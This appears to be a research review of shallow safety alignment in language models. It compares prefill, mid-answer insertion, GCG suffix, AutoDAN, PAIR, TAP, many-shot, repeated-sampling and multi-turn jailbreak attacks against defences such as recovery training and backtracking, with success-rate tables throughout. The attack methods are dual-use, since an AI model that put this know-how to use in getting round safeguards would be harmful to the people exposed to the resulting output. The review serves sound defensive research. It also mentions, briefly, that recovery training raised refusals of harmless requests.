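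The paper acknowledges that the measurements support only a "soft empirical analogue" of the assumption, and that a token probability of 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where several wordings would usually do. The weaker version is still plausible. In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to $1 - \pi$, so a token at 0.5 gets about half the gradient of a token with a probability near zero. The model would learn late tokens more slowly, but it would still learn them. Consistent with this, Bach and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the chat and base models of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on, not to zero.

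The same reasoning helps explain why recovery examples work so quickly. After 100 tokens of harmful text, the base model is very unlikely to refuse, so $1 - \pi$ is close to 1 and training pushes the model strongly toward refusal.

### When the harm is already settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming confident predictions. The argument concerns training that scores the answer as a whole. Let $h_t$ be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Position $t$ then contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

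$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

The covariance is large if some choices of token at that position lead to much more harm than others. If the first $k$ tokens determine whether the answer will be harmful, $h_t$ is the same whichever token comes next, and the covariance is zero. Training on the score then produces no gradient after position $k$, which Young calls the harm horizon. In practice the opening rarely determines the harm completely, but Young also proves that the gradient is small wherever a token has little influence on the harm.

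Young concludes that deep alignment requires a different training objective, and that better optimization or more data won't be enough. The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues suggest that the change can be modest, since they kept the usual loss and only placed harmful text before the refusal. Young's proposed objective works in a similar way, penalizing the model at every position after a harmful prefix if it doesn't begin to refuse. Suppose the base model would begin a refusal with probability $p_0$. In the ideal solution, a penalty of strength $\beta$ raises this to

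$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

For example, if $p_0$ is one in a thousand, a penalty of 7 raises it to about 52%. The less likely a refusal is initially, the larger the penalty has to be, and Young warns that it may become impractically large deep in a harmful answer. It is also unknown whether a real model could learn the ideal solution for every harmful prefix.

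### How often insertions succeed

In Lyu and colleagues' tests, inserting harmful text partway through a refusal succeeded more than 75% of the time against the standard Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B chat models. As few as ten harmful tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

The team then further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, each using the same 256 harmful requests. The first used ordinary refusals, the second used recovery examples, and the third used the team's own remedy, which trains the model on insertions. The table gives attack success rates on the 330 HEx-PHI requests, averaged over three runs, for 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

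| Further training | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery examples | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

In the first row, insertions and prefills succeeded about equally often, so having started to refuse didn't protect the model. The recovery-trained model was nearly five times as likely to fail after a 25-token insertion as after a 25-token prefill. But recovery training still cut the success of 25-token insertions by about three-quarters, so Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that it "transfers poorly" to insertions seems too harsh.

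The comparison may also understate how well recovery training works. Every recovery example in this experiment had 50 harmful tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the number up to 100 and made half of their safety examples ordinary refusals. A model trained to recover at many depths might resist insertions better, but Lyu and colleagues left varied lengths for future work.

The grading is a bigger concern. As in the 500-token prefill test, it only checked the model's next 50 tokens for common refusal phrases. If a model resumed its refusal partway through after an insertion and explained why the request is dangerous, without another "I cannot", the attack would count as successful. This probably inflates the attack success rate most for the model trained on ordinary refusals, because the other two had learned to restart the refusal from its first words. The grading is less likely to explain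 the gap between those two, since both were trained to produce the same refusals.

### Training on the worst insertions

The remedy, which Lyu and colleagues call adversarial safety alignment, borrows from adversarial training, in which developers look for the inputs that a model handles worst and train it on those. Here the search covers partly written answers. For each training request, the software inserts the start of a harmful answer at 32 random points in a refusal, which gives 32 partial answers. It scores each partial answer $\tau$ by

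$$\Phi(\tau) = H(\tau) - R(\tau)$$

$H$ is the average log probability per token that the model gives to the rest of the harmful answer. $R$ is the same average for the most likely of four standard refusal openings. A high score means the model strongly favors continuing the harmful answer over refusing. The software picks the partial answer with the highest score and trains the model to give the full refusal from that point. Half of each batch consists of ordinary instructions, to preserve the model's usefulness.

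Insertion training worked well against insertions on all three models tested. With 100 harmful tokens inserted, attack success was 10.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and 6.6% on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 35.3% and 24.8% after training on recovery examples. Results against prefills were mixed. Insertion training did better than recovery examples on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 tokens prefilled (23.1% against 29.0%), but worse on Gemma at every prefill length (for example, 13.8% against 7.1% at 25 tokens). On Llama-2, it also reduced the success of GCG, the best-known method for finding optimized suffixes, from 34.5% to 2.5%. The team didn't run GCG against the recovery-trained model, so we can't tell from this result which training is better.

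Insertion training was tested mostly against the kind of attack used in the training itself. The search tries random positions in a refusal with a fixed piece of harmful text, so an attacker who knew about the defence might find a worse partial answer that the search never tried. The paper also reports no helpfulness scores or over-refusal rate, although a model trained to break off mid-answer could easily do so when the answer is harmless. Lyu and colleagues present the method as a first step.

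An earlier method, in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, trains the model to switch to a refusal at every position of a harmful answer, which gives much more practice per example than one selected insertion does. But all the switches occur within harmful answers, so the model still doesn't practise on a refusal that has turned harmful.

### Refusal signals do not predict robustness

Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, also treat shallow alignment as one case of a wider problem. They find that injecting a short sequence of tokens at any step of an answer can substantially change how safely the model behaves afterwards. Their remedy is similar too, in that they simulate disruptions partway through answers and train the model on the results. They report that this also helps against attacks on the opening of an answer.

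A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's hidden states that is strong when the model is about to refuse and weak when it is about to comply. Park and Kim also found that how closely a model's hidden states matched this pattern did not predict how well it withstood injections, though one might expect a closer match to make a model harder to divert.

One possible reason is that refusal directions mostly capture shallow refusal signals rather than the model's judgement that something is harmful, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found. A model could then show a strong refusal signal while it is refusing and lose it as soon as the text moves away from refusal. Where researchers measure the signal may also matter. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* points out that they often read the direction from a final or averaged hidden state. It found an earlier pattern of activity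 that often persisted even when attacks such as GCG had suppressed the final signal.

Park and Kim's result is consistent with the success of J-Anchor, the defence that boosts the refusal signal whenever it falls too low. Boosting the signal can force a refusal at that moment, even if the signal's natural strength is a poor predictor of what the model will do after an injection.

Safe behaviour can be similarly misleading. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that behaved safely but remained vulnerable to changes in their hidden states. Inserting harmful text is therefore a better way to test whether a model can withstand it than relying on the model's ordinary answers or refusal signal.

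### Is depth the right measure?

An ordinary prefill puts the harmful text at the start of the response, so the length of that text is also the depth at which the model has to recover. But if the harmful text is inserted after 60 tokens of refusal, the model has to recover at a depth of 85 tokens after only 25 harmful tokens. Recovery becomes less likely with depth even after ordinary prefills, so the later position might account for some of the recovery-trained model's extra failures. Lyu and colleagues averaged over random insertion positions, so it is impossible to tell how much.

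Young offers a more complete measure. A model counts as recoverable if, at every position up to a depth $T$, it begins a refusal with at least a stated probability, for almost all harmful prefixes of a specified kind. The recovery-trained Llama-2 did well up to a given depth when the prefixes were harmful from the first word, but much worse when they began with a refusal. So a claim that a model is safe to 100 tokens is incomplete unless it specifies what text fills them.

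The probability of refusing at a single token also needs careful interpretation, because a model that doesn't refuse at one token may do so at the next. If it had an independent 5% chance of starting a refusal at each token, it would start one within 50 tokens about 92% of the time. A test would therefore have to follow the answer for a while, and harmful text could reach the user before the refusal starts.

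*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) models an answer as a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state at random. Training aims to make refusal an absorbing state, one that the process almost never leaves. This may describe a model that writes its whole answer itself, but an insertion moves the answer out of the refusal from outside. The paper also proves that several models together can reach a given level of safety with less training for each. This would help more against insertions if the models fail on different requests, but they may fail together if they all tend to continue the text in front of them.

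*ShallowDefend* questions whether safety training needs to be deep, arguing that it can stay concentrated around the decision its model records before replying. That may be enough if users can only send prompts, but it offers little protection against someone who can change the text that follows the decision.

### Who can edit an answer midway?

A person inserts text into an answer by editing the part already written and sending it back as the start of the answer. An insertion is a prefill that begins with a refusal, so only people who can prefill can make one, including anyone who runs an open model.

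Some providers of hosted models also accept a partly written answer. The documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many AI providers, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic among them (*Pre-fix Assistant Messages*), though Anthropic now accepts one only for its older models.

Developers can also alter earlier, finished answers in a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on this in recent Claude models. The check ties the model's reasoning to everything before it, so if a developer changes an earlier message, the system either rejects the request or discards the reasoning. The developer can still send the altered conversation without the reasoning. However, the model then begins a new answer, where ordinary safety training is strongest, and Lyu and colleagues' insertion rates don't apply.

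People who use a chatbot through its website or app normally can't edit its answers. They would have to get the model to write the harmful words itself in the middle of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues supplied those words in every test, so their results don't show how often a model would switch from refusing to helping without such an edit.

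## Do optimized suffixes and rewritten prompts still succeed?

An attacker who can only write the prompt has to get the model to begin the harmful answer itself. They can attach an optimized suffix to the request or rewrite it so that it no longer resembles the requests the model learned to refuse. In most tests, recovery training cut the success rate of suffix attacks by at least half, but on one model it made almost no difference to how often rewritten requests succeeded.

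### What a suffix search aims at

An automated search needs a score to compare suffixes. It is easier to score each suffix by how likely it makes a short agreeable opening than by how likely it makes a whole harmful answer. Scoring by a whole answer would be slow, and the attacker would need to have that answer already.

Recovery training should therefore help, because it makes the model less likely to continue past such an opening. A suffix that influenced only the opening could do no better than a prefill of the same opening.

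Qi and colleagues ran GCG separately against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and the recovery-trained version, searching each time for a single suffix that would work on many requests. Some searches failed, so they ran ten per model and averaged the three most successful to capture the worst case. On HEx-PHI, attack success fell from 36.5% for the original model to 18.4% for the recovery-trained one. On AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0%.

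That is a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than for prefills. A 5-token prefill succeeded on 42.1% of HEx-PHI requests before recovery training and 2.8% after. Suffixes succeeded slightly less often than this prefill on the original model, as expected, but more than six times as often on the recovery-trained one. Differences in setup probably don't explain the suffixes' higher success rate after recovery training, because the suffix tests used Meta's safety-focused system prompt and the prefill tests used none, which should have lowered the suffixes' success rate.

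Zhang, Chi and colleagues found the same pattern with backtracking. They ran GCG on 200 requests, using the model's weights to search for a separate suffix for each one. They also used AutoDAN, which rewrites the whole prompt. The table gives attack success rates and, for the backtracking models, the share of answers that included a reset.

| Attack | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | Gemma-2-2B, backtracking | Resets | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, backtracking | Resets |
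|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

GCG succeeded far more often than prefilling on both backtracking models, even though it has to make the model write the opening that a prefill supplies directly. A suffix therefore seems to weaken recovery as well as produce the opening. It can do this because it stays in the prompt while the model writes the whole answer, whereas a prefill leaves the request unchanged. Zhang, Chi and colleagues speculate that the suffix, which usually looks like gibberish, puts the model in a situation unlike anything in its training. They did not test this, but one could add meaningless text to a request and measure whether the model still recovers from a prefill.

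### Rewriting the whole request

AutoDAN produces long, readable prompts like those people write by hand to get around safety training. PAIR uses a second language model to revise a request based on the target's replies, and TAP explores several lines of revision at once. PAIR and TAP only require sending prompts and reading the answers, so they are closer than GCG to what an ordinary chatbot user could do.

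AutoDAN was the most successful attack on both backtracking models. It even outperformed a search that Zhang, Chi and colleagues designed to prevent resets.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues later tested recovery examples against all four attacks, using 50 requests from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Each cell gives attack success before and after recovery training.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | Gemma-2-9B, JailbreakBench |
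|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 72% → 34% | 68% → 29% | 56% → 18% | 55% → 26% |
| AutoDAN | 58% → 2% | 52% → 8% | 92% → 94% | 76% → 76% |
| PAIR | 18% → 6% | 19% → 3% | 70% → 60% | 74% → 62% |
| TAP | 40% → 6% | 37% → 13% | 88% → 78% | 90% → 81% |

On Gemma-2, recovery training cut GCG's success rate by more than half. AutoDAN's barely changed, rising from 92% to 94%, a difference of one request out of 50. PAIR and TAP became only slightly less successful, and each still worked on at least 60% of requests.

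Llama-2 shows the opposite pattern. After recovery training, AutoDAN almost stopped working, and GCG was the most successful remaining attack. So rewritten requests don't always get past recovery training, and results on one model don't reliably predict results on another. Llama-2 was already harder to attack with PAIR and TAP before the training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also report that recovery training made Llama-2 refuse more harmless requests, so some of its improvement may come from refusing more often in general.

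Qi and colleagues tested a more drastic rewrite, disguising a request as code, which succeeded 82.5% of the time against the original Llama-2 and 53.5% against the recovery-trained version. Requests in cipher never worked on either model. A collection of prompts shared by internet users succeeded 4.0% of the time against the original and never against the recovery-trained version. These last two results provide little evidence about recovery training because the original model already resisted both attacks.

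### Does the model fail to recognise the harm?

A recovery-trained model may come to rely on both the harmful request and the harmful text that follows it. If an attacker disguises the request, the model can rely only on the text of its answer, which may also look unfamiliar. For instance, an answer written as code would look quite different from the harmful prose the model saw in training.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues similarly suggest that AutoDAN may succeed because its prompts are very different from any their models saw in training. This is a conjecture, since they measured how often the models reset and how often the final answer was unsafe, but not whether the models recognised the harm.

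Under AutoDAN, 60.0% of Gemma's final answers were unsafe, but only 23.5% of its answers included a reset. At least 36.5% of its answers were therefore unsafe and included no reset, so in those cases the model either didn't detect the harm or detected it and didn't reset.

Llama failed in a different way. It reset in 84.5% of its answers, and 37.0% of its final answers were unsafe. These add up to 121.5%, so at least 21.5% of its answers were unsafe despite a reset. In those cases the model discarded its first attempt and then wrote another harmful answer to the same rewritten request, so a failure to recognise the harm can't fully explain the unsafe answers.

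The two failures need different fixes. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention that a provider could replace the model's second attempt with a fixed refusal whenever the model resets. With that change, AutoDAN's success rate against Llama would have been at most 15.5%, the share of answers without a reset. Against Gemma, it would still have been at least 36.5%. A fixed refusal would also make unnecessary resets worse for the user, who would get no answer.

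Zhang, Estornell and colleagues provide better evidence about recognition. They attacked the original Gemma-2-9B and prompted it every 25 tokens to classify its answer so far as harmful or not. Stopping the answer once it was classified as harmful cut attack success on AdvBench to 2% for GCG and zero for the other three attacks. With their linear probe on the model's hidden state at an inserted assistant header, the success rate was 2% for each attack.

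The original Gemma-2 could therefore identify the harm in its own answers under the same kinds of attack that often defeated the recovery-trained version. This suggests that recovery training didn't train the model to use that information while answering a rewritten request. The comparison is indirect, because both checks ran on the original model and a direct question also gives the model a plain, familiar prompt.

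Asking worked less well on other models. It left average attack success on AdvBench at 62.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 35.0% on Ministral-8B, while the probe cut it to 5.0% and 2.0%. The hidden states evidently contained information about harm that was missing from these models' answers.

Part of the problem may arise before the model starts to answer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces how models recognise a harmful request and then turn that recognition into a refusal. It found that PAIR prompts often activated both steps, but too weakly for a stable refusal, while requests with GCG suffixes could still activate the refusal step strongly. This makes sense because GCG leaves the original request intact and adds a suffix, whereas PAIR rewords the request. The difference would help explain why recovery training protected Gemma-2 better against GCG than against PAIR, though not why Llama-2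 showed the opposite pattern.

### Preference training in stages

Safety training can also reach further into an answer without recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav used ordinary pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with no refusals in the middle of harmful text, and changed only the order and staging of the training.

They first estimated how hard each pair would be for the model. The untrained model answered the request, and a separate program turned its answer $\hat{y}$, the safe answer $y^+$ and the unsafe answer $y^-$ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. With $e$ for such a list and $\cos$ for the similarity of two lists, the score is

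$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

A high score means the model's answer already resembles the safe one, so the pair is easy. Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs from easy to hard and split them into three stages. Within each stage, training began with the easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones. About half of a stage's pairs were in use after a quarter of its training steps.

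The method keeps the usual DPO objective, which for each pair minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. The bracket measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the safe answer than the reference model does. As the bracket grows, the updates shrink. At the end of each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference, so the bracket returns to zero and the updates grow again. The gap between safe and unsafe answers jumped at these points and ended about 2.5 times as large as with ordinary DPO.

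The team started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety behaviour other developers had removed. They trained each on about 7,400 preference pairs. The data needed a lot of cleaning because only 11.8% of the pairs in two widely used safety datasets had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

The table compares ordinary DPO with staged training. "Plain requests" is the average share of harmful answers on three test sets with no attack. The last column averages the results for PAIR and two automated suffix searches, BEAST and a random search. Its figures are calculated from the paper's averages over all five attacks, which include prefilling.

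| Model | Plain requests | GCG | BEAST, PAIR and random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.2% → 13.9% | 23.6% → 10.4% | 34% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.1% → 13.3% | 31.6% → 13.4% | 49% → 40% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10.3% → 2.6% | 16.4% → 2.7% | 34% → 9% |

Staged training did better than ordinary DPO against every attack on every model, though the smallest gain, against PAIR on Llama-3, was within the variation between training runs. Prefills of 20 harmful tokens still succeeded between 15.3% and 29.1% of the time. Prefills of the same length succeeded only 3.4% of the time against Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama-2, but the models and graders differ too much to tell which training method is better.

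It is less clear which part of the method is responsible for the improvement. Kumar and colleagues also tested an earlier method that updates the reference model between stages but shuffles the pairs within each stage. GCG then succeeded on 34.3% of requests to Qwen3, slightly more than with ordinary DPO. Introducing harder pairs gradually, without separate stages, gave 21.7%. Combining the two gave the 13.4% in the table, so on that model the stages helped only when the pairs within them went from easier to harder.

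The training carried over well to unfamiliar topics. For kinds of harm that made up less than 5% of the training requests, the share of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 29.7% with ordinary DPO to 7.5%. For the common kinds, it fell by a similar proportion, from 16.5% to 4.4%. The weak result for PAIR on Llama-3 suggests that unfamiliar wording may be harder to handle than unfamiliar topics.

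The experiments don't show how much staged training would improve a finished chat model's resistance to attacks. Kumar and colleagues applied it to the ordinary releases of the three models, but tested them only on plain harmful requests, nearly all of which the models already refused before the training.

### Old suffixes and fresh searches

The GCG figures in this study are for a transferred attack, in which Kumar and colleagues found suffixes on the ordinary released models and then tried them on the newly trained ones. They re-optimized the BEAST, PAIR and random search attacks by running a new search against each trained model.

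Averaged over the three models, transferred GCG succeeded 24% of the time after ordinary DPO and 9% after staged training, a relative reduction of almost two-thirds. The re-optimized attacks succeeded 39% of the time after ordinary DPO and 24% after staged training, a relative reduction of less than two-fifths.

The transferred suffixes may have barely increased the rate of harmful answers. With no attack, the models gave harmful answers to 23.5% of plain requests after ordinary DPO and 9.9% after staged training, about the same as with the suffixes. The requests came from different test sets, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, the GCG column may mostly measure how often the models refuse harmful requests in general.

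Tests that use transferred suffixes understate the risk because each suffix exploits quirks of the model it was optimized against. Further training changes those quirks, so an old suffix can stop working even if a new search would quickly find another.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested its models on a fixed collection of attack prompts made for other models, then ran PAIR, TAP and GCG directly against them. The direct attacks generally succeeded more often. Transferred GCG is still used, for example in *DACE* (2026), a defence paper that finds suffixes on a substitute model and applies them to the defended one. *DACE* also runs AutoDAN, partly to check whether a defence relies on spotting odd-looking suffixes.

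GCG needs a model's weights, so an attacker without them can use it only by transferring suffixes optimized on another model. Transferred GCG results are still useful for judging what that attacker could do, but the attacker could also use PAIR or TAP, which work through the prompt alone. For a model with published weights, the relevant result is the one where GCG is re-optimized against that model.

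The main results on recovery training hold up fairly well by this standard. Qi and colleagues searched for attacks on the models they were testing, as did Zhang, Chi and colleagues. A determined attacker could still exceed the 18.4% and 19.0% success rates that Qi and colleagues report, because each of their suffixes had to work on many requests. Searching for a separate suffix for each request would probably succeed more often, and repeated sampling could also raise the rates.

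Zhang, Estornell and colleagues don't specify in their description of the attacks whether they searched for new prompts after recovery training. If they reused prompts made for the original models, AutoDAN's 2% success rate on Llama-2 would be much less reassuring. The result for Gemma-2 would be, if anything, worse than it looks, because even old prompts would have succeeded 94% of the time.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also suggests a possible defense against rewritten requests. It trains a defender model and an attacker model that writes readable prompts against each other. The defender outperformed other methods by an especially large margin against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are also readable. Developers could apply the same idea to recovery examples by pairing the harmful text with rewritten requests as well as plain ones, so that the model is also trained to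 stop when the request looks unfamiliar.

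## Do more examples, turns or attempts wear recovery down?

An attacker who can only write prompts can fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying (many-shot prompting), send the same request many times, or spread the request over a long conversation. Repeated attempts wear down recovery-trained models, though more slowly than ordinary ones. There seem to be no published tests of recovery-trained models against many-shot prompts or long conversations, so the evidence on those has to come from related defences.

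### Many examples

Many-shot prompting exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that five examples of harmful compliance had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. They also measured how likely a model was to write a particular harmful answer after $n$ examples, and found a power law:

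$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely. $C$ sets its overall level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra examples reduce it, and $K$ is its floor. If $K$ is zero, the relation plots as a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic axes.

Ordinary safety training raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. The team then trained models to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples and tested them on up to 30, with the same result. An attacker can make up for a higher $C$ by adding examples. With $K$ at zero, multiplying $C$ by $c$ multiplies the number of examples needed by $c^{1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.25, a 20% rise in $C$ would roughly double that number. This may be enough protection for a model that accepts only short prompts, but not for one that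 accepts prompts as long as several books.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), a later study that shares an author with the first, reports a better result from training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and others were many-shot prompts that ended with the assistant breaking the pattern and responding properly. With the longest test prompts, the rate of inappropriate responses to three sets of harmful questions fell from 21–46% to at most 4%. On a fourth set, in which the examples showed the assistant insulting the user, it fell from about 97% to at most 3%. The training did not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

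The slope also flattened. On three of the four sets, extra examples no longer made the bad response more likely. On the fourth they still did, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples. That many examples would take up about four times this model's context window, but many newer models have far larger windows.

They attribute the flatter slope to training on prompts that used made-up speaker labels as well as the model's own. The length of the test prompts may also have mattered. Their harmful-question prompts had up to 49 examples in training and 48 in testing, whereas Anil and colleagues tested prompts with three times as many examples as they had trained on. Resistance to many-shot prompts may be strongest within the trained number of examples, just as recovery from prefills is strongest within the trained depth.

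This comes closest to testing recovery training, but the harmful text was in earlier answers, and the model refused at the start of a new answer rather than partway through one. Even *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, which trains models to refuse at any position and tests them against six attacks, includes neither many-shot prompts nor long conversations.

Recovery training should at least raise $C$, because it makes the later tokens of a harmful answer less likely as well as the first few. But we can't infer anything about $\alpha$ from this.

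Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, give some reason to expect that extra examples would still help the attacker. They tracked the hidden state for a fixed harmful request as the number of examples before it rose from 1 to 16. In both models they examined, it moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. They interpret this as a temporary form of fine-tuning on the harmful examples:

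$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\Delta Z$ is the shift in the hidden state, $\eta$ is a step size and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss on example $i$. The derivation assumes that reading the examples has the same effect as a training step on them, so it can't prove this. The formula also averages over the examples, so adding more would not produce a larger shift unless $\eta$ grew too. However, the measured drift doesn't depend on this theory.

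If a recovery-trained model drifts in the same way, it will stop treating the request as harmful, and only the text of its own answer will be left to trigger recovery. The examples would weaken that cue too, because each shows an assistant completing a harmful answer. More examples would therefore probably make recovery less likely. Researchers could test this by prefilling the same harmful text after different numbers of examples and measuring how often the model stops.

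Whoever runs the model can also add text to the prompt. Chen and colleagues report that placing one example of a refusal after the user's request greatly reduces attack success. They say the example moves the request's hidden state back towards the harmful region. That can't be literally true in models like Llama, where later text doesn't affect the hidden states of earlier tokens. The example must act on the positions that follow it, where the answer begins.

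The placement of defensive text seems to matter. When Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before a 205-example prompt, attack success fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings both before and after the prompt cut it to 2%.

### Many attempts

Software can generate an answer greedily, by always taking the most likely token, or by sampling tokens at random. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at temperature 1 the software follows the model's probabilities exactly. Many safety tests use greedy generation, including the main tests of backtracking and all those in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. But an attacker who samples can resend the same request to try for a different answer.

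Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested this with plain harmful requests. Switching from greedy generation to temperature 1 raised the share of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 14.4% for ordinary Llama-3-8B, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for the backtracking version. Random sampling can make a model answer a request it would usually refuse, and a model that can reset has another chance to refuse. Drawing two answers from the ordinary model and keeping the safer one was still less safe than drawing a single answer from the backtracking model.

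They then drew ten answers per request and counted the requests that produced at least one unsafe answer. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of an unsafe answer, the probability of at least one in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

When $p$ is small, this is close to $kp$ for small $k$, so ten attempts are nearly ten times as dangerous as one. The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rates.

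| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts, measured | Ten attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 25.2% | over 80% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, backtracking | 7.6% | 39% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 14.4% | 66% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, backtracking | 2.8% | 16% | 24.7% |

Backtracking helped at every number of attempts, but a failure rate that was small for one answer became substantial after ten. Some of the increase may come from grading errors, since Llama Guard 2 is more likely to make at least one mistake when it grades more answers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, almost 10% of requests that received ten safe answers would have at least one flagged.

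All the measured rates are below the formula's predictions because requests differ in difficulty. The ten samples for any one request are independent draws. Across a whole test set, however, a request refused on the first attempt is more likely to be one the model nearly always refuses, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the average first attempt. In an extreme case, the backtracking Llama would always fail on 2.8% of requests and never on the rest, and its failure rate would stay at 2.8% however often the attacker tried. The measured 16% lies between that and the formula's 24.7%.

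Because requests vary in difficulty, it is also hard to predict what happens after more attempts. If every request had a 2.8% chance per attempt, 94% would produce an unsafe answer within 100 attempts. A beta distribution, a standard way to model probabilities that vary, can match both measured Llama figures but predicts only about 39%. Ten samples are too few to show which prediction is closer.

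*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines a pattern that earlier studies had found in both mathematics problems and attacks on models. With $s_k$ for the average success rate within $k$ attempts, $-\log s_k$ falls as a power of $k$. This may seem odd, because for any single request the chance of avoiding success is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. But an average over requests can fall much more slowly. If $p$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average chance of avoiding success would be

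$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The requests with very small $p$ keep the average up long after attacks on the easy ones have succeeded. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) adds that in a finite test set, the hardest request eventually dominates the average and the decline becomes exponential again. This happens later in larger test sets, so a trend from a small benchmark can mislead when extended to thousands of attempts.

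Zhang, Chi and colleagues call their backtracking models "asymptotically" safer because the unsafe rate grew more slowly with repeated attempts. But at temperature 1, any answer with a nonzero probability will eventually appear, so unlimited attempts would defeat models with or without backtracking. Backtracking increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. Providers can make those attempts harder by limiting repeated requests, but not if the attacker runs the model themselves.

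Attackers can vary the sampling settings as well as repeat the request. Qi and colleagues tried such an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and recovery training cut its success rate from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct. This fits their account of shallow alignment, since random sampling can miss the opening refusal. The benefit varies a good deal with the requests, as MaliciousInstruct was easier to attack than HEx-PHI before recovery training but harder afterwards.

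These tests repeat the same prompt. An attack such as PAIR, which revises the request in response to the model's replies, may do better on later attempts than on the first.

### Long conversations

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages, each of which may look harmless. The model's earlier replies stay in its context, so a gradually escalating conversation may work partly like a many-shot prompt whose examples the model wrote itself. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of such conversations, models' safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then dropped sharply.

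Recovery examples start from a plainly harmful request, so they do little to train a model to recognise harm that builds up over a conversation. The closest evidence comes from circuit breakers, a defence that also acts while the model is generating a response, by disrupting the internal states associated with harmful output. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that 54.2% of automated escalating conversations still succeeded against a model with this defence. That figure is approximate because language models graded the conversations, and their grades sometimes differed from the researchers' own.

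*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, argues against deep safety training and tests that argument on long conversations. Before each reply, its model assesses what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then decides whether to comply or refuse.

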